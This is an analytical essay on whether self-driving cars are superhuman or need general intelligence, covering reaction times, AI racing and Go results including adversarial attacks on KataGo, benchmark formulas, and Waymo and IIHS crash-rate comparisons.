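Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 20 metres before braking. A machine that takes 0.3 seconds, a figure assumed for illustration, covers about 4 metres. If both brake at 8.3 metres per second squared, the hardest braking that NIEON uses, each needs another 11 metres to stop. The machine stops about 10 metres short of the child, while the human driver hits her at about 22 mph.

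The machine's result is far better, but both drivers recognized that a child was in the road and made the same decision. A dog could also have noticed the child. A camera connected to the brakes by a simple rule might outperform every human in this test without any concept of a child.

Part of a human driver's reaction time is spent moving a foot from one pedal to the other, which a self-driving car doesn't have to do. Schumann and colleagues allow their simulated driver 0.2 seconds for this, during which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 3 metres.

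Speed also accounts for much of Waymo's advantage in the Chandler study. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the car's better performance than NIEON mainly to earlier responses. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve by impact. The Waymo car may have responded earlier because it processed the same evidence faster, saw the other vehicle sooner with better sensors, or better predicted what the other driver would do. Only the last would suggest better thought, and the study does not distinguish among the three.

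### Machines that beat champions

Racing provides a tougher human baseline than ordinary traffic because the opponents are among the best in the world. Sony's program Gran Turismo Sophy competed against top players of the racing video game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Peter Wurman and colleagues, who built it, reported the results in *Nature* in 2022. In July 2021, Sophy set faster laps than the human players when driving alone, but a team of four Sophy cars lost to four humans by 86 points to 70. After further training, Sophy won the rematch that October by 104 to 52.

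The first match shows that driving fast and racing well are different skills, since overtaking and defending a position depend on what other drivers do. Sophy also had an advantage over its human opponents, because the game gave it exact positions and speeds while they had to judge them from a screen.

Elia Kaufmann and colleagues described Swift, a drone built at the University of Zurich, in *Nature* in 2023. Swift used an onboard camera and computer to race three champion pilots, one at a time, through seven gates on a physical course. The pilots had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time.

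Swift collided with its opponent in four of its ten defeats, hit a gate in four, and was simply slower in the other two. Human pilots could sometimes hit a gate and keep flying, but the researchers had not trained Swift to recover from a crash. They also warned that its vision could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training, for instance because the lighting had changed. Ordinary changes in daylight would hardly affect a human pilot who had learned the course.

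In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi against human pilots, including former world champions. It flew at up to about 96 km/h with a single forward-facing camera. The win is stronger evidence than one in the developers' own laboratory because the organisers, rather than the developers, set the course.

Compared with champion pilots, these machines were "superhuman" on the days they won, but only on a course of known gates, without pedestrians, roadworks or a passenger who feels ill and needs to stop.

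### Superhuman on average, beaten by amateurs

Average results can hide serious weaknesses. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a version of the chess computer Deep Blue that beats the world champion and then loses to an amateur, and asks whether it would be good at chess. Something very similar has happened in Go.

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat it, and reported in 2023 that this attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. A moderately experienced human would see the danger coming, but KataGo does not react until it is too late.

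People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

The attack exploited a weakness that millions of games of self-play had not removed and that has proved difficult to repair. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from the known attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the old attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

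KataGo's superhuman results are nonetheless genuine, since anyone who plays it in the ordinary way will lose. The attacks show that a player this strong can still lack knowledge that a weaker player has.

Roads differ from Go in that few people search for ways to make a car crash. But traffic produces so many combinations of events that one may expose a weakness by chance, even if the software performs well on average. Kusano and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring Waymo's software to do about as well as NIEON or better within separate groups of scenarios, divided by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. Good results with cars therefore cannot make up for poor ones with cyclists. They do not expect the software to outperform NIEON in every variation. Their grouping would expose a general weakness with cyclists, but it could miss one that appears only when,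 say, a cyclist is carrying a mirror.

### What a superintelligent car or fleet would look like

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If a car had the mind of a thoughtful adult running a thousand times as fast, the two seconds before a woman stepped into the road would feel to it like 33 minutes. It could consider whether she had seen it, whether she was hurrying for the bus across the street, and what the driver behind would do if it braked. It would still need about 11 metres to stop from 30 mph, because faster thinking doesn't improve its tyres' grip. A car that merely reacts in 0.3 seconds isn't a speed superintelligence, because it does only one of the things a human mind can do.

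Bostrom's collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing intelligence across many general domains. A fleet of self-driving cars would not qualify just by sharing knowledge about roads. It would also have to do things like design a better bridge or settle a legal dispute. The fleet does share its experience more thoroughly than any community of human drivers. If one car finds a flooded underpass, ten thousand others can avoid it within seconds. But identical cars also share their mistakes. A weakness like KataGo's would be present in all of them, whereas human drivers tend to go wrong in different ways.

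The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It would understand things that people could not work out however long they had. Such a car might slow for a hazard that no expert could have predicted, because it had noticed a connection that no person understood.

An observer on the street would struggle to tell the three forms apart, or to distinguish any of them from good sensors. A car that brakes for a cyclist in the dark may simply have lidar. Researchers could test this by giving a panel of expert drivers everything the car had sensed and unlimited time to study it. If the drivers reached the same prediction after an hour, the car's advantage was speed. If they repeatedly failed to predict what the car predicted correctly, that would be some evidence of superior quality, though only in driving. A narrow program that had picked up a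 statistical pattern could produce the same result.

### The ceiling problem

Crash avoidance is a poor test of superintelligence because the scores have a maximum. Burden makes the general point that two systems can both score 99% on a test and still differ in ability if the test contains nothing hard enough to separate them. Once a car avoids nearly every avoidable crash, a much more intelligent driver could score only slightly higher.

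Waymo's 2022 software came close to the best possible result in the Chandler study. It avoided a crash in 84 of the 91 driver positions. In three others, a vehicle hit it from behind, and Scanlon and colleagues judged that neither foresight nor evasive action would have helped. A superintelligent driver could therefore have avoided at most four more crashes, and some of those may have been physically unavoidable.

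Instead of uninformative percentages, Burden proposes measuring how hard a task a system can handle. For a program that solves mazes, this could be the largest maze it solves reliably. For a car, it might be the shortest distance at which a dummy pedestrian can step out and the car can still stop in time. This test would separate good drivers from bad ones, but it leaves little room for a superhuman score. At 30 mph, the machine with a 0.3-second reaction already stops in about 15 metres, and no driver with the same brakes could stop in less than 11, so greater intelligence could shorten the stop by only about 4 metres.

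A test that began earlier would leave more scope for foresight. A driver who suspects that someone is behind a parked van can slow down in advance, but a careful human can do that too, and a very timid car could avoid hitting anyone by slowing down for every van. To detect unusually good prediction, examiners would have to measure journey times as well as safety, since a driver who knew which vans had people behind them could safely pass the rest at full speed. Performance would have a ceiling here too, because no car can arrive sooner than the road and the speed limit allow, so evidence of superintelligence would have to come mainly from tasks other than driving.

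### A formal margin over experts

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a test that covers many tasks. The scale takes its name from Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can use, and its top level is superintelligence. Chojecki divides tasks into families and compares the system with groups of human experts in each. The comparison uses a standardised margin:

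m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_A is the system's average score in the family, on a scale from 0 to 1, q_H is the experts' average, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between the system's and the experts' scores. This standard deviation is large if the system is far ahead on some tasks and behind on others. The system must reach a threshold, for example m = 2, in every family.

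Requiring a controller to beat the experts in every family of tasks can prevent it from passing on driving skill alone. If a battery had 40 families and two of them involved driving, a car that beat the experts only in those two would fail in the other 38, however much its driving improved. This protection depends on who chooses the families, because the car would pass a battery made up entirely of driving tasks.

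The margin has a serious flaw, which is that adding similar tasks raises it even if the system gets no better. Suppose a family contains 25 emergency-braking tasks, on which the system averages 0.92 and the experts 0.90, and s is 0.10. Then s/√n is 0.02 and the margin is 1, which is below the threshold. If the examiners add 375 similar tasks and the averages and s stay the same, s/√n falls to 0.005 and the margin rises to 4, so the system passes easily.

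This happens because the denominator is a standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The margin therefore measures how confident we can be that the system is ahead, while a claim of superintelligence is about how far ahead it is. Dividing by s alone would give 0.2 in both cases and correctly show a small lead, but examiners would then need to decide how large a lead counts as "far above" the experts, since the formula doesn't specify this.

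The ceiling problem also returns in a worse form. If the experts score a perfect 1 in some family, such as recognising a red light in daylight, the system can match them but never beat them, so a true superintelligence would fail the whole test because of one easy family. Chojecki recognises that gains near the top of a scale are not comparable with gains in the middle, and stretches the scale when measuring overall progress, but still uses the raw scores for the margins.

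It is unclear whether the rule requires a sufficient margin in every family or only in at least 95% of them. The definition states both requirements, which makes the second redundant. Chojecki says the lower figure is there as a reminder, but the paper's proof that some systems will eventually become superintelligent relies on reaching only 95%. With 40 families, the looser version would allow failures in two.

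The margin is one of six requirements. The others include low costs, good coordination between agents and a high rate of successful self-revision and adoption of new tools. Some of these go beyond what most people mean by superintelligence, since a mind that understood everything but had stopped modifying itself would not qualify. Chojecki also lets examiners use the best existing automated systems as the baseline instead of human experts. A car could then be far better than any human at every task in the battery and still fail because another machine was just as good.

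## Does driving anywhere a person can drive require general intelligence?

At Level 5, a car would have to drive wherever a typical person can. Some people suspect that only a generally intelligent machine could do this, because driving eventually involves almost every kind of problem people face. They call driving "AGI-complete", a term adapted from the theory of computation.

### What "AGI-complete" means

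Computer scientists compare the difficulty of problems by reduction. One problem reduces to another if we can turn any method for solving the second into a method for solving the first. Finding the middle value of a list reduces to sorting it, because we can read off the middle value once the list is sorted. A problem is "hard" for a class of problems if every problem in the class reduces to it, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. The best-known examples are the NP-complete problems. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP.

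By analogy, driving would be AGI-complete if a general intelligence could drive and a machine that had mastered driving could be used to do everything else a person can do, such as writing a letter or diagnosing an illness.

Nobody has shown how to turn a letter-writing task into a driving task. The nearest attempt is a joke by the LessWrong user Viliam, replying to kraemahz (2022) in *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* Viliam imagines a barrier with two gates appearing in front of a fast car. A sign on one gate says that driving through it will cause X, and a sign on the other says the same of Y, so any ethical choice between X and Y becomes a steering decision. Mathematics could be turned into driving in the same way, with a sign saying that the left-hand road is open only if some theorem is true. But Level 5 doesn't require a car to cope with such a sign, because a typical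 driver couldn't prove the theorem either.

Most people who raise the question have a weaker claim in mind, that no machine could drive everywhere without general intelligence, whether or not its driving software could do anything else. They have to base their argument for this on what driving demands. The analogy with NP-complete problems is also misleading, because a method for solving an NP-complete problem has to work on every instance, while drivers are allowed some failures. kraemahz asks whether above-average performance in normal traffic could make up for worse-than-human performance in extreme situations. If it could, a narrow machine might be good enough without understanding everything it meets.

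### Horns, roadworks and muggers

Discussions of this question usually start with the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. It will meet something odd about every hundred miles, but after a million miles of testing, its engineers will have only about one recording of each kind.

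Ullrich and colleagues add that the range of rare situations is open-ended, because a changing world keeps producing new ones. Engineers usually respond to a failure by adding a function for it. A siren detector may help a car make way for an ambulance, but it won't stop the car from driving into wet concrete. Each addition also makes the system more complicated and, in Ullrich and colleagues' view, less flexible, whereas people handle odd situations by adapting.

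Handling many of these situations depends on understanding other people. Brooks, in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), describes his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where parked cars make the streets so narrow that nobody can pass a stopped vehicle. The driver behind has to decide whether to sound the horn, and the right choice depends on why the vehicle has stopped and how its driver will react. A gentle toot usually moves someone who has stopped to read a text message, but it would be rude to someone helping a frail passenger out of a car. Tooting at a delivery driver who is waiting for a signature achieves nothing, while a loud blast may shame a plumber into finding a parking space.

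Brooks also describes a morning when he drove to the end of his one-way street and found that roadworks had closed the only legal exit, so he had to go the wrong way down a one-way street to get out. An empty car that refused to break the law would have stayed there, with others queuing behind it. A self-driving car also has to judge what a gesture means and whether the person making it has authority. It should obey a police officer who directs it onto the pavement, but it should probably ignore the same gesture from a delivery driver who just wants it out of the way.

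When a driver should break a traffic rule sometimes depends on local custom. In the discussion of kraemahz's question, ChristianKl reports a habit described by a woman from Karachi. If a motorcycle pulls up beside you at a red light and there is little traffic, you drive on, because the rider may be about to mug you. kraemahz lists other hostile acts a car would have to recognise, such as someone boxing it in, throwing paint at its cameras or posing as a road worker to steal its cargo.

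These examples show that good drivers use a lot of knowledge about people, but not that driving requires every human ability. Brooks has never claimed that it does. When a reader suggested in 2019 that fully autonomous cars would need almost complete AGI, Brooks replied that he was "not so sure".

Some of the examples have also become less persuasive. In 2017, Brooks thought no deep-learning network of the time had any chance of following an officer's instructions to a line of cars. Waymo now says its vision-language model helps with situations such as an officer's hand signals. The problem isn't solved, though. According to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, Waymo said in November 2026 that it had filed two safety recalls to improve how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct the traffic.

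### Ways to manage without it

ChristianKl argues that a car only has to make the kinds of decision that people make in a few seconds, so it can do without much of what a general intelligence can do. It never has to plan a career, for example. But a quick decision can depend on a lot of knowledge. A driver who brakes because a ball has rolled into the road decides almost instantly, using what she has learned about children over decades. The time limit restricts how long the machine can reason, but does much less to reduce what it needs to know.

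Another forum user, quanticle, points out that people don't handle kraemahz's hostile situations especially well either. Most drivers would have no good way to deal with someone who stood in front of the car to delay them. quanticle proposes designing the car to do what people do, even when this differs from the written rules. This should work for common rule-breaking, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked van, because recordings of human drivers contain many examples. The recordings contain far fewer examples of drivers escaping from a blocked junction, and a car that has only copied the manoeuvre may use it when it isn't justified.

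Comparing driverless cars with human drivers also misses attacks that work better on machines. Viliam suggests that a gang could stop a driverless car by standing across the road, whereas a human driver might recognise a robbery and keep going. The gang could even use cardboard figures. If criminals adapt to the cars in this way, the long tail will include situations that no recording of human driving could have prepared the cars for.

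A driverless car can often stop when it can't interpret a scene. Brooks gave this as a reason why early driverless services would be easier to build than a true replacement for human drivers. If stopping is safe, the car only has to detect that it can't interpret the scene, which is easier than interpreting it. However, a car that misinterprets a scene with high confidence will keep going. Stopping can also hold up other traffic. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), blames Waymo for traffic jams that lasted hours across the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

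Maps and sensors can replace some understanding too. A person on an unfamiliar road in fog has to work out where the lane goes from a few clues, but a car with a detailed map already has that information, and its radar can detect vehicles the person can't see. Waymo describes its maps as a kind of memory that leaves the onboard computer free to deal with whatever is new, such as a detour. Maps are less useful when the whole problem is new. At Brooks's blocked junction, the car could use a map to work out how far it would have to drive illegally, but the map wouldn't help it decide whether to do so.

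Finally, the car can ask a person. Brooks says that Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light because they can see that the power is out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, argues that driving with this kind of help is only semi-autonomous and has "literally nothing to do with AGI". He was responding to disclosures about how often cars run by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that has since closed, requested help. If a taxi service succeeds but its cars need people to interpret some scenes, it still relies on those people's general intelligence. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, accordingly treats the rate of human intervention as the key measure of success.

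Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and his description of the remaining work makes general intelligence seem less necessary. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called driving a "very special-purpose task" and one of thousands of things people do. He called progress a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. His team got through two or three nines in five years. Patel put the human standard at one mistake in about 400,000 miles, which is better than 99.999% reliability, counting each mile as a separate test.

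On this account, developers make a car reliable through a long series of repairs, without ever reaching a point where it suddenly needs a human-like mind. But Karpathy may be too optimistic in expecting each remaining nine of reliability to take the same amount of work. The last nines may depend mostly on handling situations that nobody has thought to address, and Ullrich and colleagues' objection to adding functions one by one is strongest for those situations.

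### Would a general intelligence be able to drive?

Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that an AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive at least as well as a person. He wrote that a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence, but that driving is a "lower bound" on it, which would mean that AGI can't arrive before cars that drive as well as people. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would spread over the next 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away. Marcus makes a similar inference from the difficulty of driving without remote help.

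The logic is sound, but both premises are questionable. Brooks took Urmson to mean that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. In an interview quoted by one of Brooks's readers, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Self-driving technology could take decades to spread after it works, because people have to build the cars, pass the laws and replace the old fleet. Urmson's estimate therefore doesn't establish when a car will first be able to drive anywhere.

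Whether driving is part of general intelligence depends on the definition. The definitions from Morris and colleagues and from Hendrycks and colleagues don't require physical skills, so a system could meet either one without being able to steer a car. Brooks would have a good reply if the definition covered everything a person can do, since most adults can learn to drive.

Brooks also called driving a "very low bound", which implies that machines would master it well before most other human abilities. That now looks doubtful. By 2025, GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, while no car could drive everywhere a person can. Hans Moravec, another roboticist, observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Slow progress in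 driving is therefore poor evidence that progress in other fields will be slow, but it is still evidence against any claim that current models can do everything a person can.

### Knowing how to drive and driving

A general model might correctly answer questions about every country's traffic code, why an ambulance needs room and how to recover from a skid. To drive, it must also choose the right action many times a second. If it took two seconds to interpret a scene, a car travelling at 50 km/h would move about 28 metres in that time.

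Waymo does not let its vision-language model steer because the model is slow and has poor spatial awareness. The slowness is a limit of the car's computer, and faster chips or smaller models could remove it without making the model more intelligent. A faster chip would not fix poor spatial awareness, which is a gap in ability that can make the model misjudge where a cyclist is.

A driving model must also run quickly, which limits its size. Patel guessed that the networks in cars might have only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, but said he didn't know the real figure. Karpathy thought the general point about speed was roughly right. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, so the models with the broadest knowledge are the hardest to run fast enough to drive.

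Patel suggested that new driving systems could nonetheless get common sense from such models with almost no extra work. Developers might no longer need to train a car to understand someone waving it down the road, for example. Karpathy was unsure how much common sense the systems would gain this way, since these models still make mistakes and have gaps. He also thought a special-purpose system may in one sense be harder to build, because it doesn't simply emerge from training a general one.

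A general intelligence that thinks too slowly to drive a car could instead build a controller to drive it. Human engineers can't calculate a braking command every tenth of a second, but they can write and train software that does. An AI that was a good enough engineer might likewise produce a Level 5 car even if it couldn't drive one. Brooks's lower bound would then hold only in the sense that the AI could build a system that drives.

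### Is there a shortcut?

In August 2026, Waymo argued that better AI alone would not be enough for self-driving. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He said that even models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, and that a car on the road cannot go back and try again. He also argued that better AI can't fully make up for missing sensors.

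Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are taking the opposite approach, developing end-to-end networks that they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Tesla uses only cameras. Its purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, started in one city, but Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, said, "There's no fundamental reason that we are limited to Austin." Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) reports that he attributed the choice to the small number of cars available. Karpathy also considers Tesla's strategy more scalable than Waymo's, though he used to lead the Tesla team.

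Waymo's claim is hard to check because neither the interview nor the company's blog post includes test results for the end-to-end systems Waymo tried. The claim may also be about a design that Waymo's rivals don't use. Ullrich and colleagues give Tesla and Wayve as examples of "modular end-to-end" designs, which are trained as a whole but keep some separate parts that engineers can inspect. Waymo's system has moved in the same direction, from many small modules to a few large models. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about how much checking, mapping and sensing to add to a large learned model.

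Each side also has money at stake. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators and the rest of the industry to adopt favour a company with 15 years of testing. Tesla has the opposite incentive, because a rule requiring lidar or detailed maps would undermine its camera-only design, and it is offering the Cybercab to selected private customers for $29,990 plus $299 a month. Newer companies such as Wayve and Waabi would benefit if better models could replace years of driving experience.

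Tesla's recent progress provides some evidence. In his summer 2026 post, Brooks wrote that all of Tesla's taxis had a human driver on board or in a car following behind. But in August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cites Tesla's own safety report for 608,130 miles driven in Dallas without a safety monitor by 18 October.

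Tesla also had more driverless vehicles registered in Texas than Waymo in mid-November (1,507 to 1,321), though a registered car may not be carrying passengers. But TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's total unsupervised driving at about one million miles in September, against Waymo's 200 million.

If these reports are right, a company can run a driverless taxi service using only cameras. The reports don't show that Tesla's cars would meet whatever safety standard Waymo uses, or that they could drive anywhere. The service operates in five Texas cities, according to Teslarati, so Tesla's cars, like Waymo's, still operate only in certain areas.

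### What survives at Level 4 and Level 5

The strict version of the thesis fails at both levels, because nobody knows how to turn the ability to drive into the ability to do everything else. The weaker version also fails at Level 4, because Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver and have nothing on board that would count as general intelligence under the definitions compared earlier. Their developers choose the streets, map them and let the cars stop or call for help. But the taxi services do not show that a car could operate even in these cities if nobody answered its calls for help.

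At Level 5, the developers lose most of these aids. They can't restrict the car to easy streets, and stopping is acceptable only where a typical driver would have to stop too. If remote staff interpreted difficult scenes, it would remain unclear whether the car could do so alone. A car that met this standard by itself would have to read improvised signs, guess what strangers intend and occasionally judge that breaking a rule is right, in situations that neither its training nor its designers had prepared it for. This is a strong case that Level 5 driving requires broad and flexible cognition, the level at which Chollet placed it, one step below general intelligence. The case doesn't extend to AGI, because the car could do all this without being able to write a letter or learn chess.

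Changing the roads could lower the requirement further. Brooks expects fully autonomous cars to arrive first in places that have adapted their infrastructure for them. For example, a transmitter at roadworks could send directions to a car. The car would need less understanding, but if it relied on such help, it could not drive everywhere a person can.

### The case for keeping the controller narrow

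Even if a general intelligence could drive, engineers might not want it to. Ullrich and colleagues say that an AI in a car with no human driver must either never make an error or have a monitor that detects its errors and intervenes in time to prevent a catastrophe. Never making an error is unrealistic, and monitoring is much easier if the AI has a narrow job. When a controller's only output is a path for the next few seconds, a separate program can check whether the car would hit something, exceed the speed limit or need more grip than its tyres have if it followed that path.

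A controller with wider discretion is harder to check. At Brooks's blocked junction, a monitor that strictly enforced traffic law would stop the car from taking the sensible way out. If engineers allowed the car to break the law when justified, the monitor would have to determine whether each violation was justified, which would require some of the same understanding as the controller.

A narrow system isn't necessarily easy to verify. Ullrich and colleagues compare modular designs with end-to-end ones, and a single network that did nothing but drive could still be impossible for engineers to interpret. They also warn that fixed, hand-designed connections between modules limit a car's ability to cope with an open world. So the argument for a narrow controller is strongest when its surroundings are limited too. Brooks says that his company's warehouse robots work without remote operators,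 and that anyone nearby can take hold of one and redirect it.

For a taxi that stays within a few mapped cities, a narrow controller that stops in situations it can't resolve is probably the better choice. Waymo compromises by using a more general model for guidance and a separate layer to check the resulting path. The choice is harder for a car meant to go anywhere, because the discretion its controller would need to get out of the blocked junction also makes the controller difficult to check.

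## What do crash statistics prove about a driving system?

A driverless-taxi company can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. Waymo has by far the longest public record of this kind. Its Safety Impact hub, a web page of crash data, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This was still the latest edition in late November 2026.

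| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo also claims 841 fewer injury crashes, which follows from the rates. Over 271.3 million miles, a driver at the baseline rate would have been in about 1,023 injury crashes (3.77 × 271.3). Waymo's cars were in about 182 (0.67 × 271.3), or 841 fewer.

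Waymo (2026) counts these as crashes prevented, which is right only if people would otherwise have driven all of those miles. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles from July to September had no rider aboard. If that share held for the whole record and people would have driven none of the empty miles, they would have been in about 533 injury crashes, and Waymo would have prevented about 350. The true number prevented is probably higher, since taxi drivers also drive empty between fares. The 82% doesn't change, because it compares crashes per mile.

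### How Waymo builds the human baseline

The human crashes come from police reports, and the human mileage comes from state estimates of traffic. Waymo uses data from the counties where it operates and counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven relatively few miles on them, so the 82% doesn't measure how well the cars drive there. Freeways are safer for human drivers. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers in the 50 largest US urban areas had 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways.

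Waymo counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad if we compared it with one crash in 200 miles.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human baseline to allow for this. Without the correction, the baseline would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Some correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but the company acknowledges that a national estimate may not be right for its cities. The airbag comparison has no such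 correction and still shows an 82% difference.

The last step is to weight the baseline by location. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its fair baseline is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Waymo makes this adjustment using much smaller areas, so the baseline can change when the service spreads to new streets. Waymo gave the San Francisco baseline as 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in an earlier edition of the hub and 6.71 in the latest one.

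Skipping these steps can make the cars look worse than they are. A federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report even trivial contacts, and Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives the example of a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Human drivers rarely report such contacts to the police, so there is no equivalent count for human drivers to compare with Waymo's raw total.

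### An independent count

Waymo chose and calculated its own baseline, although it publishes the data and its researchers have described the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made a separate comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 on Level 4 cars, some with a human supervisor. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, from which they dropped those on private land, under manual control or without a real crash.

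The researchers read the remaining 736 descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. For human drivers in the same urban areas, they used police-reported crashes and did not correct for underreporting.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
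|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction was between 60% and 75%, with 95% confidence. The Austin figure is almost meaningless, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its baseline.

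The method depends on judgement, often about vague descriptions. Teoh and colleagues checked their decisions against signs of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". Their decisions therefore tracked police involvement but were often wrong in individual cases. By including every "maybe", they probably overcounted Waymo's crashes. They also could not match the human drivers by time of day, and some of the government's mileage estimates changed so sharply in 2024 that the researchers suspected a data error. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

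### Why the San Francisco figures differ

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues report a reduction of only 35%. Part of the gap arises because the 35% covers every crash a person would report, including those that only dent a door. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a 76% reduction, though the Waymo rate is based on only five crashes.

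The larger disagreement is about how often human drivers have injury crashes. Waymo's human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. Without the correction for underreporting, it is about 4.56, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars worked mainly in the city itself, but the figures for human drivers cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Crash rates per mile are generally higher on dense city streets. Waymo weights its baseline towards the streets its cars use, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over a much wider region. They defend this as a reasonable and simple comparison, but acknowledge the mismatch.

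Waymo's baseline better reflects how people would drive on the same streets, and the 35% reduction is probably too low. It is also imprecise, since an interval around the 25 crashes runs from 4% to 58% below the human rate. The independent study is more useful as evidence that the overall advantage remains without Waymo's modelling than as an estimate for San Francisco.

### What rare crashes can establish

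Serious crashes matter most, but Waymo has had very few. The latest edition of the hub lists 55 fewer such crashes than expected, a 94.82% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. Two of the three happened in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix, according to the city figures.

Luck could easily have turned three crashes into one or six. To allow for this, statisticians use the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count when independent events happen at a steady average rate. If the true average for this distance were λ (lambda), the chance of seeing three or fewer serious crashes would be:

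e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

The exact 95% interval for λ, the expected number of serious crashes, runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At the lower end, the chance of seeing three or more crashes is 2.5%. At the upper end, the chance of seeing three or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both ends by the mileage gives a range of 0.23 to 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles, against about 21 for the human baseline. Even the upper end is 85% below the baseline.

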